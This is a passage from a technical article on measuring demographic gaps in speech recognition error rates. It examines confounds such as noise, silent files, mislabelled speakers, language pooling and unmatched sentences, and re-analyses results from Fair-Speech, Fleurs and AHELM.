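A study would have found no gender gap if it had covered only anchors, and a very large one if it had covered only debates and entertainment. In prepared speech, women had fewer errors than men, but the difference (p = 0.005) missed significance only because Garnerin and colleagues required a p-value below 0.001.

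However, role does not fully explain the overall gap. Among occasional speakers, the average WER was still 49.0% for women and 38.6% for men. Some other difference between these women and men must contribute, and it seems to vary by show, since the recogniser made more errors for women on some programmes and more for men on others.

Garnerin and colleagues offer another explanation for the anchors' results. Their recogniser adjusted to each voice using the available speech from that person. Women supplied only 23% of the speaking time in the training data, so the unadjusted model probably fitted their voices less well. Anchors talk long enough for the adjustment to correct this, but occasional speakers may not. The researchers suggest repeating the test without the adjustment to show whether anchors benefit from their way of speaking or from the amount of audio. Whisper and similar models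 do not adjust to individual speakers in this way, so they may not show the same pattern.

### Noise and microphones

Background noise masks quiet consonants, and a distant microphone picks up more echo and less voice. Noise is usually measured relative to the speech:

signal-to-noise ratio in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(power of the speech / power of the noise)

Herron and colleagues removed all recordings with a signal-to-noise ratio below 10 decibels before they compared groups in Fair-Speech. At 10 decibels, the speech is ten times as powerful as the noise.

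Poor sound is likely to raise the error rates of people with old devices or noisy homes. Herron and colleagues give the low-income speakers in Fair-Speech as an example. It is less clear whether poor sound affects men or women more, and this depends on who recorded where. Kjartansson and colleagues avoided much of the problem by seating everyone in a sound-insulated room, 30 centimetres from the same type of microphone. Volunteers for projects such as Common Voice, by contrast, use whatever equipment they have.

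Attanasio and colleagues found files in Fleurs, mainly in Spanish, that contain no speech at all. Most of them were labelled "female". Given such a file, a recogniser either outputs nothing, which counts as a 100% error rate, or outputs words that nobody said. The team filtered these files out, but other researchers may not have noticed them.

A single silent file can produce most of a gap. Meta's MMS had a CER of 5.8% for women and 5.0% for men on the Spanish development set of Fleurs, which has 130 recordings of women. One silent file among those 130 would add about 0.7 points to the women's rate, nearly the whole gap. It would affect every other recogniser in much the same way, so agreement between models would not reveal the fault. Attanasio and colleagues published a list of the silent files, so anyone can check whether the development set contains one.

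### Missing and unreliable labels

A comparison between women and men can include only recordings with a gender label. In Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 24.0*, 47% of the Basque recordings have none. If people who don't give their gender have worse microphones or stronger accents, the labelled recordings will understate the recogniser's error rate. The measured gender gap also changes if, for example, more women than men with poor microphones leave out their gender. Nobody can predict the direction of these effects, but an analyst can compare the error rates of labelled and unlabelled recordings in the same language.

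Wrong labels usually shrink a gap, because they mix the groups. If the groups are the same size and a share *p* of each has the wrong label,

measured gap = (1 − 2*p*) × true gap

With 5% of labels wrong, a true gap of 2 points is measured as 1.8 points on average. The loss is close to this average in a large test set, but it can be much larger in a small one.

In *MLS*, Pratap, Xu and colleagues (2020) describe Multilingual LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks in eight languages. They used a classifier to infer the readers' gender from their voices. They trained it on English readers and measured its accuracy as 95% in English, 96% in Dutch and 94% in Polish. They report no check for Portuguese, whose test set has five readers labelled as women and five labelled as men. If the classifier is 95% accurate there too, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten labels is wrong,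 and a single error would put one reader of the wrong gender in a group of five.

A gender classifier will also tend to mislabel women with low voices and men with high ones, who are the speakers who could show whether pitch or gender matters more.

Other traits that affect errors, such as Parkinson's disease, often have no label. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) cites a study of older adults in which WER ranged from 15% to 34% for people without cognitive impairment and from 23% to 34% for people with memory complaints, mild impairment or dementia. The lower ends of these ranges differ by 8 points. If a fifth of a test set's older speakers had such an impairment and none of the younger ones did, an 8-point effect would add 1.6 points to the age gap.

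Schooling can have a similar effect. In *Vimarsha*, Gemini Pro's error rates for graduates and for people with no schooling differed by more than 5 points, a difference largely absent in the other systems. If the older women in a test set had spent fewer years at school than the older men, Gemini Pro could therefore show a gender gap that the other systems did not.

### Faulty reference transcripts

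If the reference transcript is wrong, a recogniser that writes what the person said is marked wrong. Audiobooks are prone to this because readers skip or change words, or use a different edition of the book.

To build Multilingual LibriSpeech, Pratap and colleagues cut the audio into pieces of 10 to 20 seconds and transcribed each with an older recogniser. They then searched the book for the passage that best matched each rough transcript and used that passage as the reference. For the development and test sets, people listened to the recordings and corrected clear errors. The text before correction differed from the corrected text by 12.1% in the Portuguese test set and 3.1% in the Spanish one.

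Without these corrections, many of the apparent recognition errors in Portuguese would have been transcript errors. When there are only a few readers, transcript errors can also affect one gender more than the other. If they added 12 percentage points to the error rate of one woman out of five, the women's average would rise by 2.4 points.

The matching process can hide a gap as well. Pratap and colleagues discarded every piece whose book text differed from the rough transcript by more than 40%. This removed wrong passages, but also speech that the older recogniser transcribed very badly. If that recogniser did worse on one group, the filter removed more of that group's hardest recordings, so the group looks easier to recognise than it is.

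### Test material seen in training

A recogniser makes fewer errors on recordings that were in its training data. If all the test recordings were in the training data, every group's error rate would be too low, and the gaps between groups would probably shrink. If only some were, the recogniser would appear to work better for the group with more of them.

This is hard to check because many developers do not publish a list of their training data. Attanasio and colleagues looked for signs of it by comparing each dataset's official training part with its test part. On the parliamentary speeches in VoxPopuli, Whisper's average WER was 12.6% on the training part and 13.6% on the test part, while SeamlessM4T's was 11.3% and 12.7%. The gender gap also changed direction, as it did on Common Voice.

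| VoxPopuli recordings | Whisper, women minus men (points) | SeamlessM4T, women minus men (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Training part | −0.80 | −0.77 |
| Test part | +0.31 | +0.16 |

The change of direction is weak evidence of an effect on the gender gap, because the difference between the two sets of recordings could also explain it, as with Common Voice, and the gaps on the test part vary by about 3 points between languages. Still, a researcher who used the training part for extra data could report the opposite result.

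A model can also gain an advantage without having seen the test recordings. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues, 2025) lists Common Voice and Multilingual LibriSpeech among the training data for two NVIDIA recognisers. Multilingual LibriSpeech keeps its test readers out of its training set, so Canary may not have been trained on their voices. But it was still trained on audiobooks that follow the same transcription conventions as the test recordings. A comparison then favours whichever group has more of its recordings in a collection used for training.

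### Pooling several languages

Pooling languages can cause larger distortions than any of these factors, because error rates differ so much between languages. If a recogniser gets 10% of words wrong in language A and 50% in language B, for women and men alike, but language B makes up a larger share of the women's speech than of the men's, the pooled error rate will be higher for women.

| | Women | Men |
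|---|---|---|
| WER, language A | 10% | 10% |
| WER, language B | 50% | 50% |
| Share of words in language B | 70% | 30% |
| WER, both languages pooled | 38% | 22% |

The pooled error rates for women and men differ by 16 points, although the recogniser is equally accurate for both in each language. Calculating each gender's error rate in each language and then averaging the two languages with equal weight gives 30% for both genders.

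Differences in the mix of recordings from women and men may explain part of the gender gap in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Tools for Iberian Languages*. The benchmark combines seven existing datasets and reports one overall error rate for each sex. Most of its 11 recognisers made more errors for women. The largest gap, 17.1 points, was for Canary-1B-v2, which does not support Basque and produced nearly random output in that language.

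The Spanish and Turkish recordings have no labels for sex, so the comparison leaves them out. The table shows how the labelled recordings are divided among the other languages. The figures for Basque, Catalan and Galician come from Kjartansson and colleagues, and the last row is the benchmark's totals minus those figures.

| Language | Women's recordings | Share of women's total | Men's recordings | Share of men's total |
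|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 3,858 | 35% | 3,278 | 40% |
| Catalan | 2,321 | 21% | 1,919 | 24% |
| Galician | 4,264 | 38% | 1,324 | 16% |
| Portuguese and German | 685 | 6% | 1,623 | 20% |

Basque alone cannot explain the gap, because it makes up a larger share of the men's recordings than of the women's. If Canary had a WER of 100% in Basque and 10% in each of the other languages for both sexes, the pooled WER would be 41% for women and 46% for men, a gap in the opposite direction.

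The result changes if Canary also failed on Catalan and Galician. The three languages make up 94% of the women's recordings and 80% of the men's. If the WER were 100% in all three and 10% in Portuguese and German, the pooled rates would be about 94% for women and 82% for men. The mix of languages would then create a gap of 12 points, nearly three quarters of the reported gap.

Canary's overall results make it plausible that it also failed in languages other than Basque. Its WER averaged 62% over the benchmark's seven languages. Most systems did well in Spanish, Portuguese and German. If Canary's WER was about 10% in each of those and 100% in Basque, it must have averaged about 100% in Catalan, Galician and Turkish.

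Even so, the counts do not show whether the mixture of languages caused the gap, because it is unclear how the benchmark averaged the error rates for each sex. Its overall scores are averages of the error rates for each language, with all languages weighted equally. If it calculated separate scores for women and men in the same way, the mixture cannot have caused the gap. Publishing women's and men's error rates for each language would test this explanation.

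The results for ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 and SeamlessM4T also fit this explanation. Their error rates were stable across languages, so an uneven mixture of languages would have little effect on them, and they were the only two systems without a clear advantage for men. But they were also the two most accurate systems overall, and low error rates leave less room for any gap, whatever its cause.

All the systems in the benchmark transcribed the same recordings, which weakens the study's argument that the disparity is real because the gap appears in systems with very different designs. If the mix of languages differs between the groups, it would shift the systems' results in the same direction whenever they make more errors in the same languages. The study itself attributes the lower error rate of recordings without a sex label to language, since all of them are German.

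### When to leave the differences in

Removing every difference between the recordings is not always right, because some differences also exist in daily life. Herron and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which question they want to answer. One is whether a recogniser makes more errors because of how a group's voices sound, and the other is whether members of the group get worse transcripts when they use the product.

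Suppose doctors at a hospital dictate their notes, and the recogniser gets 5% of words wrong in ordinary sentences and 20% in sentences full of drug names, whoever is speaking. Because the women and men work in different departments, sentences full of drug names make up 30% of the women's dictation and 10% of the men's. WER will then be 9.5% for women and 6.5% for men. The gap would disappear if everyone read the same sentences.

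Both results are correct. The women do spend more time fixing their notes, and the hospital should know this before it buys the software. To help them, the developer would need to improve the recognition of drug names, not add more recordings of women's voices.

Having every group read the same sentences can hide a large part of the recognition errors a group normally experiences. In Mojarad and Tang's study of African American English, recognisers did much worse on utterances without "is" or "are". If the speakers had read standard sentences aloud, the test would have missed that difference, though it could still have measured the effect of their pronunciation.

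For each factor, it helps to check whether it also exists outside the dataset. Someone who lives on a noisy street will have background noise when using a voice assistant, so a study of users' experience should keep that noise. Noise that is there only because the researchers recorded the men in a corridor should be removed. Silent files, wrong transcripts, wrong labels and recordings the model was trained on distort the answers to both questions. The mixture of languages in the Iberian benchmark does too, because its Galician recordings have three times as many women as men, unlike Galicia's population.

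A test can keep the differences between recordings and still be unrealistic. In many read-speech collections, volunteers read sentences from Wikipedia or old books that they would never say themselves. If women and men get different sentences, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the voice from that of the text, and it does not measure how well the recogniser handles their own words. Measuring users' experience requires recordings of what each group says in the places where its members use the recogniser.

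## How can one dataset support opposite conclusions?

Three teams have measured gender and age gaps on Fair-Speech, Meta's collection of spoken commands from 593 people in the United States, and their results conflict. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which accompanied the data's release, reported about twice as many errors for men as for women. Herron and colleagues found no general gender or age difference when they compared only speakers alike in every other recorded trait. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (April 2026) again reports large gender gaps, and an age gap that runs in opposite directions for Whisper and Qwen3-ASR.

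### How Meta collected the recordings

Meta paid people to record voice assistant commands on mobile devices. The commands covered seven topics: music, taking photos and videos, utilities, notifications, calls, messages and dictation. Each prompt described a situation, such as searching for a song or making plans with friends, and speakers chose their own words. Veliche and colleagues preferred this to having people read aloud, because readers pause differently and may mispronounce unfamiliar names. The dataset has 26,471 recordings, about 45 per person. They last 7.4 seconds on average and about a minute at most.

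The groups differ greatly in size, with 180 Black speakers and 124 white speakers but only 17 Middle Eastern or North African speakers. Almost half of all speakers are aged 31 to 45. Most transcripts were checked until three annotators agreed, and a linguist at Meta who scored 200 of them found an error rate of 1.5%, so faulty transcripts are unlikely to explain the gaps.

### The 2024 results

The table gives WER for Whisper large-v2 and for a model that Meta trained on over two million hours of social media video.

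| Group | Speakers | Whisper large-v2 | Meta's video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 321 | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Men | 272 | 7.91% | 5.75% |
| Ages 18–22 | 84 | 4.46% | 3.79% |
| Ages 23–30 | 95 | 4.62% | 4.13% |
| Ages 31–45 | 285 | 7.48% | 5.16% |
| Ages 46–65 | 129 | 3.65% | 4.62% |
| Black speakers | 180 | 9.52% | 4.90% |
| White speakers | 124 | 3.96% | 4.03% |
| First language English | 482 | 6.11% | 4.66% |
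| Other first language | 111 | 3.78% | 4.71% |

Veliche and colleagues report Whisper's relative gender gap as 51% because they divide the difference in error rates by men's rate, which is the higher one. The same difference is 105% of women's rate.

They also compared groups with a regression that allows for differences between individual speakers, using only the video model. In the regression, men's error rate was 1.39 times women's, compared with 1.51 times in the raw figures, and Black speakers' rate was almost twice white speakers', compared with 1.2 times. Native and non-native speakers had nearly equal raw rates, but the regression gave non-native speakers 18% fewer errors, a significant difference, so even within the first paper, the conclusion about first language depended on the calculation. The results probably differ because a few people with very many errors can dominate a pooled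 rate, while the regression limits their influence.

Veliche and colleagues explain the gender gap with sociolinguistic theory, which holds that women tend to speak in a more standard way. But they also point out that, among Black speakers, men made many more of the recordings than women did. They intended their regression to deal with such confounds, but the version they describe includes only the trait under study and the individual speaker.

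This uneven ethnic mix is unlikely to be the only cause of the measured gap between men and women, which was 4.1 points. Whisper's error rate was 9.5% for Black speakers and about 4.0% for everyone else. Black speakers made 29% of the recordings. If men made three quarters of those, Black speakers would account for 49% of men's recordings and 14% of women's, and the mix alone would produce a gap of 1.9 points. If men made all of them, the gap would be 3.6 points. These estimates are approximate because they count recordings instead of words.

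### Comparing speakers who are alike in other traits

Herron and colleagues ran Whisper's medium model and two models from Meta's older wav2vec 2.0 family on Fair-Speech, and got the same pattern as in 2024. Several results made them suspicious, including the size of the gender gap and the peak in errors at ages 31 to 45. The models also had slightly higher error rates than average for native English speakers, and lower ones for several non-native groups.

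They suspected that the groups were unbalanced, so they compared people who differed in only one trait. To test gender, for example, they could compare women with men among low-income Black native English speakers aged 31 to 45. They repeated this for other combinations of ethnicity, age, income and first language, then used a t-test to check whether the average difference was zero.

The gender and age differences were no longer significant. Black speakers still had more errors than otherwise similar people, and white speakers had fewer. Herron and colleagues conclude that gender, age and income probably have no broad effect on recognition.

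They also explain the odd result for native speakers. When they split that group by ethnicity, only the Black native speakers did worse than the rest. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* gives the same explanation, since the native speakers in Fair-Speech are disproportionately Black or Native American.

### Other reasons why the gender gap might vanish

The matched groups are very small. Two genders, four age bands, seven ethnicities, three income levels and two classes of first language make 336 combinations, with an average of fewer than two speakers in each. Herron and colleagues estimate that detecting a 10-point difference takes about 35 speakers per group, and Whisper's gender gap in the 2024 release was only 4 points. A non-significant result from so few people does not show that the recogniser is equally accurate for women and men. Showing that would require a confidence interval narrow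 enough to exclude any gap that matters. The method can detect some differences, since the one between Black and white speakers remained significant after matching, but that difference was larger before matching.

Averaging across ethnic groups could also hide a gap concentrated in one of them. Suppose a recogniser gets 11% of Black men's words wrong and 4% of everyone else's, and Black men make half of the men's recordings. The pooled gender gap is 3.5 points. But if each of the seven ethnic groups has equal weight, the average gap is only 1 point, because six groups have no gap and one has a gap of 7 points. That average would not be significant in a t-test on the seven gaps. The same thing can happen in the real comparison, which has many more combinations. Herron and colleagues report that men did much worse in some combinations and women in others.

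Koenecke and colleagues found a larger gender gap among Black speakers, which makes this more plausible. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* also supports it, reporting consistently higher error rates for men, although both studies took their Black speakers from the same collection of interviews. Relying on significance alone is risky, because a reader who saw only one of the second study's non-significant differences could have concluded that there was no gap.

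Matching also discards recordings that have no match. *Model based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (2022) criticises this loss of informative data and notes that a good match may not exist. If a combination of matched characteristics contains only men, those men are excluded from the gender comparison, however badly the recogniser does on them.

Before comparing groups, Herron and colleagues removed speakers and recordings with error rates more than three standard deviations from the mean. A broken file or a repetition loop could explain why some speakers had an average WER above 100%, but removing these speakers also removes people for whom the recogniser really fails. One man with a WER of 150% raises the average for 272 men by half a point, so eight such men could produce the entire 4-point gap. They removed noisy recordings, which is sensible when studying voices but hides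 errors that people with poor equipment would get.

The paper is unclear about whether these filters also apply to the unmatched results. It describes them as steps in every analysis, but also says that the unmatched results show the data "without conditioning or manipulation". If the unmatched results include the outliers, part of the apparent effect of matching on the gap may come from the outlier filter instead.

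The chart of matched results is also a problem because, according to its caption, each point is a statistically significant difference. Suppose there are 20 matched comparisons. In 16 of them, men's error rate is 3 points higher, but the groups are too small for the difference to be significant. In the other four, the difference is significant, with men's error rate 20 points higher in two and women's 20 points higher in two. The four significant differences average zero, while all 20 average 2.4 points higher for men. The caption doesn't make clear whether the t-test used all the comparisons or only those in the chart.

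Matching speakers on ethnicity does not match them on accent. Meta's *Improving fairness and robustness in speech recognition* (2023), which announced the dataset, calls self-reported ethnicity a poor indicator of accent. Women and men with identical labels may still speak differently, which could either create or hide a gender gap in error rates.

The re-analysis is a good reason to reject the general claim that men's speech is harder to recognise. It leaves open whether recognisers make more errors for Black men than for Black women, but anyone with the dataset could check by calculating the two error rates.

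### The same recogniser on other recordings

If men's voices caused the gap, it should appear in other datasets too. *Fairness in Automatic Speech Recognition Isn’t a One-Size-Fits-All* (ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues, 2025) tested the small version of Whisper on a tenth of Fair-Speech and on three other English datasets.

| Test recordings | WER, women | WER, men | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
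| Fair-Speech commands | 7.1% | 15.2% | 8.2 |
| Audiobooks | 7.3% | 7.9% | 0.6 |
| Video calls between friends, many accents | 29.1% | 31.3% | 2.2 |
| Clinical interviews | 20.1% | 21.1% | 1.1 |

Men had higher error rates in every dataset, but the gap was large only in Fair-Speech. Women's error rates were about the same on Fair-Speech as on the audiobooks, while men's were almost twice as high on Fair-Speech. Something must be unusual about the men's recordings in Fair-Speech or the men who made them.

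Fine-tuning a recogniser on a dataset can shrink the gender gap measured on it. ElGhazaly and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on Fair-Speech speakers who were not in the test set, without trying to balance the genders. On the test recordings, men's error rate fell from 15.2% to 8.4% and women's from 7.1% to 5.2%, which reduced the gap from 8.1 to 3.2 points. The fine-tuned model got worse for both genders on audiobooks, with error rates of about 13%, and error rates on the clinical interviews roughly doubled. The model had apparently adapted to Fair-Speech, perhaps to its dialects, typical commands or recording conditions.

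### An age gap that changed between two tests of one model

In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Srishti Ginjala and colleagues tested nine recognisers to see whether those that use a large language model to write the transcript are more biased. They report that people aged 46 to 65 had the highest error rates of any age band with Whisper and the lowest with Qwen3-ASR, and attribute this to the models' design. The table compares some of their results with those Veliche and colleagues published for Whisper small in 2024.

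| Recogniser and test | 18–22 | 23–30 | 31–45 | 46–65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small, 2024 | 5.6% | 6.7% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Whisper small, 2026 | 6.8% | 8.2% | 13.4% | 12.8% |
| Whisper medium, 2026 | 4.8% | 7.0% | 8.9% | 11.8% |
| Whisper large-v3, 2026 | 5.0% | 5.8% | 7.4% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B, 2026 | 4.3% | 4.9% | 8.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, 2026 | 3.5% | 3.9% | 6.4% | 2.8% |
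| wav2vec 2.0, 2026 | 28.5% | 29.7% | 37.7% | 25.7% |

Even the 2026 figures don't fully support the claim about Whisper, because the small model did worst on ages 31 to 45. A bigger problem is that the first two rows come from the same model and dataset but differ sharply in the oldest band, where the error rate is 5.1% in one test and 12.8% in the other. In the three younger bands, they agree to within 1.5 points. Neither ageing voices nor Whisper's design can explain the difference in the oldest band.

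One possible cause is the length of the recordings. Whisper processes 30 seconds of audio at a time, and some Fair-Speech recordings last about a minute. If the 2026 test passed only the first 30 seconds to Whisper, every later word would count as deleted. About 220 recordings of 45 seconds each, 4% of the oldest band's total, would be enough to add nearly 8 percentage points to its error rate. wav2vec 2.0, which can process a whole recording at once, had its lowest error rate on this band, as did Qwen3-ASR. But the smaller version of IBM's Granite also did worst on ages 46 to 65, so Whisper's limit may not be the whole explanation. Counting the deleted words in long recordings would show whether they were cut off.

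The same discrepancy affects the results for ethnicity. For Whisper small, Black speakers' error rate was similar in the two tests, at 17.0% in 2024 and 18.6% in 2026, but white speakers' rose from 4.5% to 10.5%. The ratio between the groups therefore fell from 3.8 to 1.8 with no change in the model. Inserted words account for 0.8 points of the 10.5%, so nearly all of these errors are deleted or substituted words. That would fit with some of the speech never having reached Whisper.

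Ginjala and colleagues conclude that larger Whisper models treat Black and white speakers more equally, since large-v3 had error rates of 10.2% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers. In the 2024 results, the previous version, large-v2, had rates of 9.5% and 4.0%. The apparent improvement may come from whatever raised white speakers' error rate in the newer test.

### Did everyone say the same sentences?

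On its dataset page, Meta describes the Fair-Speech commands as "unscripted" and says that participants made them up from a list of topics. Veliche and colleagues explain why they chose not to have people read text. Ginjala and colleagues wrongly write that everyone read the "same prompted sentences", and conclude from this that any difference in error rates must come from the sound or the model.

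Differences in wording could cause any gap in the dataset. When people ask for music, women and men, or people of different ages, may choose artists whose names are harder or easier to recognise. Suppose a recogniser gets 5% of ordinary words wrong and 40% of names. If names make up 10% of men's words and 4% of women's, the word error rate will be 8.5% for men and 6.4% for women, even if their voices are equally easy to recognise.

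The mistake also undermines the study's claim that Common Voice's varied sentences hide a gender gap that Fair-Speech reveals. Common Voice gives volunteers sentences to read, so their gender has little influence on the words, whereas in Fair-Speech the speaker's gender could influence every word. Wording is therefore better controlled in Common Voice, which shows almost no gender gap, than in Fair-Speech.

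This doesn't prove that wording caused the gap. Herron and colleagues counted how many of each speaker's words were missing from an English dictionary and found little difference between groups. But that measure is crude, because it misses differences in grammar and sentence length, as well as names that are also ordinary words, such as "Prince" or "Queen". Their matched comparison doesn't control for wording either.

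Some of the findings from April 2026 do not depend on the mistake. All nine recognisers transcribed the same recordings, so if one makes fewer errors than another for Black speakers, the choice of words cannot be the only reason. The gaps also describe how well each recogniser worked for these particular speakers, provided it received the complete audio.

### Checks before accepting a gap

A reader should start with the collector's own description of the data, because later papers can describe the data incorrectly. Here, one paragraph on Meta's page is enough to rule out the claim about identical sentences.

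Comparing the results group by group with earlier ones for the same model and data also helps. Whisper small's overall error rate on Fair-Speech was about 9% in the 2024 test and 11.5% in the 2026 one. Different rules for spelling and numbers could plausibly explain that increase, but they could hardly explain one of almost 8 points in a single age band.

Herron and colleagues suggest another test, comparing groups that should not differ. If a recogniser seems to do much worse on people of 40 than on people of 28 or 55, the groups probably differ in something other than age, and the same imbalance may affect the gender comparison. This test requires age labels that mean the same thing throughout. In the interviews behind *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, "age group 2" means 20 to 29 in Washington, DC, and 30 to 50 in three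 other places.

For a gender gap, the most informative table gives the number and error rate of women and men in each ethnic or accent group. It should include results with and without the most extreme speakers, to show whether a few people produce the gap. Readers cannot learn this from an overall fairness score. *ASR-FAIRBENCH* (Rai, Rahangdale and colleagues, 2025) ranks recognisers by a score based on a tenth of Fair-Speech, so anything unusual about the men's recordings can affect the ranking.

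Finally, researchers should test the same recogniser on speech that someone else collected in a different way. If the gender gap shrinks from 8 points to 1, as it did for Whisper small, the first dataset is poor evidence about women and men in general.

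## How can a comparison hold the sentence constant?

The Fair-Speech results are hard to interpret partly because the speakers chose their own words. If women and men say the same sentences, differences in vocabulary, names or sentence length cannot cause a gap in their error rates. Researchers can select sentences that both groups happened to record, have everyone read one passage, or use software to produce the same words in different voices.

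### Comparing recordings of the same sentence

A matched-sentence comparison uses only the sentences that at least one woman and at least one man recorded. The recogniser transcribes these recordings, and the analyst calculates an error rate for each one. For each sentence, the analyst averages the women's and men's error rates separately, then subtracts the men's average from the women's. The mean of these differences across all the sentences is the estimated gender gap.

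| Sentence about | WER, woman | WER, man | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 4% | 2% | 2 |
| Football | 8% | 6% | 2 |
| History | 11% | 10% | 1 |
| Foreign cities | 30% | 27% | 3 |

The error rates range from 2% to 30% because some sentences are much harder than others, but the differences only range from 1 to 3 points. A paired t-test works with the differences alone:

t = (mean difference × √n) / (standard deviation of the differences)

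where n is the number of sentences. Here t is 4.9, which is significant even with four sentences. An ordinary t-test, which ignores which recordings share a sentence, gives 0.25 for the same numbers, because the 2-point gap is small compared with the spread between sentences.

Real readings of a sentence agree much less closely than these. If both groups' error rates have the same standard deviation σ, and the women's and men's rates on the same sentence have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean difference is

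without matching: 2σ² / n

with matching: 2σ²(1 − ρ) / n

The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which here is ρσ², and this gives the second formula. Dividing the first variance by the second gives 1/(1 − ρ). With a correlation of ρ = 0.6, the ratio is 2.5, so 100 matched sentences measure the gap as precisely as 250 unmatched sentences per group.

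A correlation of 0.6 is plausible but not certain. *Synthetic Twins* (Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues, 2026) compared Turkish recordings with synthetic readings of the same sentences in a copy of the speaker's voice. The error rates on the two versions had a rank correlation of 0.44 to 0.62, depending on the synthesiser. With correlations in that range, matched sentences would give the same precision as 1.8 to 2.6 times as many unmatched ones, though the correlation between two human readers might be higher or lower than between a person and a copy.

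Matching also requires the analyst to drop every sentence that only one group recorded. With a correlation of 0.6, the matched comparison is less precise than the unmatched one if fewer than 40% of the sentences remain. Matching may still be better, since adding unmatched recordings does not remove a systematic difference in wording. Where no two people said the same thing, analysts can adjust for wording approximately with sentence embeddings, which represent a sentence's content as a list of numbers. *Model based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* and *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (2026) use this method.

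Readers should check whether a study's "matched" recordings contain the same words. In their 2020 test, Koenecke and colleagues matched recordings on age, gender and length. The words were identical only in a separate comparison of short phrases. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* reports more than 2,000 matched utterances in the 2020 test but mistakenly describes their wording as identical.

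### How Fleurs provides matched sentences

Few multilingual collections have several people reading each sentence. *FLEURS* (Conneau, Ma and colleagues, 2022) does, because its makers wanted the same content in every language. It uses 2,009 sentences from English Wikipedia that human translators had already put into 101 other languages, divided into 1,509 for training, 150 for development and 350 for testing. Each sentence keeps the same number, from 1 to 2,009, in all 102 languages.

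Three native speakers recorded each sentence in each language, with a target of at least 30% of each sex "when possible". Other workers then checked the recordings against the text and discarded any that did not match, which left between zero and three per sentence. In the first version, about 21.5% of the sentences had no recordings. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026) reports an average of 2.3 recordings per sentence.

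The 30% target was not met everywhere. Pratap and colleagues counted 352 recordings by women and 63 by men in the Finnish development set, so at most 63 sentences can be matched. Matching is practically impossible in Hausa, because the Fleurs test has only one recording by a man. *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025) gives error rates by gender for seven versions of a Hausa recogniser, and the men's WER is always 28.6%, 35.7% or 42.9%. These values fit a single 14-word sentence, in which each extra error adds 7.1 points.

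Fleurs also does not identify the speaker of each recording, so an analyst can pair recordings of the same sentence but cannot easily check how many people made them. Attanasio et al. and Pratap et al. measured gender gaps on Fleurs without this pairing, so a matched analysis of the same transcripts could still show how much of each gap came from wording.

### The matched test in AHELM

Stanford's *AHELM* tested 17 systems from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba on the English Fleurs recordings. It ran a paired t-test on matched sentences and an ordinary t-test on all the recordings.

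The degrees of freedom show how much data each test used. A paired test has one fewer degree of freedom than it has pairs, so the 130 reported here mean that 131 sentences had usable recordings by both women and men. The ordinary test has two fewer than the number of recordings, so its 645 mean that it used 647 recordings. As the test set has 350 sentences, well over half lacked a usable recording from women, from men or from both.

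The table shows the three systems with a p-value below 0.05 in either test, and three others for comparison. A positive t means fewer errors for women.

| System | Matched, t | Matched, p | All recordings, t | All recordings, p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.30 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.38 | 0.02 | 2.52 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2-Audio Instruct | −0.19 | 0.85 | 2.13 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (002) | 1.51 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
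| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.17 | 0.87 | −1.22 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | −0.27 | 0.78 | −1.02 | 0.31 |

The paper's abstract singles out Gemini 2.5 Pro for "group unfairness" with a p-value of 0.01, but the table lists 0.02, which is correct for a t-statistic of 2.30.

Two significant results out of 17 are weak evidence. If no system had a gender gap, a 5% threshold would still produce 17 × 0.05 = 0.85 false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, there would be a 21% chance of two or more, but all the systems transcribed the same recordings, so one unusual reader can produce several false alarms at once. The table in *AHELM* marks every p-value below 0.1, which doubles the expected number of false alarms to 1.7. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.003. None of the Fleurs p-values is below that.

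Qwen2.5-Omni is the only system with a significant result in both tests. The matched recordings are part of the full set, so this is not a replication.

For Qwen2-Audio Instruct, the apparent advantage for women disappeared when the comparison used matched sentences. Matching leaves a smaller sample, which makes a gap harder to detect, but the estimate also changed direction and now slightly favors men. Women may have read easier sentences in the full set, or the unmatched recordings may include a few men whom the model transcribed badly. The model also sometimes adds a phrase such as "The speech is in English, saying" before the transcript, which counts as six wrong words regardless of the speaker's voice. If that happened more often on men's recordings by chance, it would look like a gender gap.

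In the matched test, 13 of the 17 systems lean towards fewer errors for women. That too could come from a handful of readers.

The non-significant results don't rule out real gaps. The tables give t and p but not the gaps in percentage points. Suppose the error rates have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.6 within pairs. With 131 pairs, the standard error would be 0.8 points, and the 95% interval would extend about 1.5 points either side of the estimate. The test would usually miss a real gap of one point.

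*AHELM* also tested the systems on LibriSpeech, where sentences can't be matched because readers recorded different parts of books. The significant results there all favoured men. The strongest was for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose t of −3.22 would pass even the corrected threshold. But the test treats 2,000 recordings as independent, and LibriSpeech's two test sets have only 73 readers between them. The same model showed no sign of a gap on the matched Fleurs sentences.

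### Speakers, microphones and translations still differ

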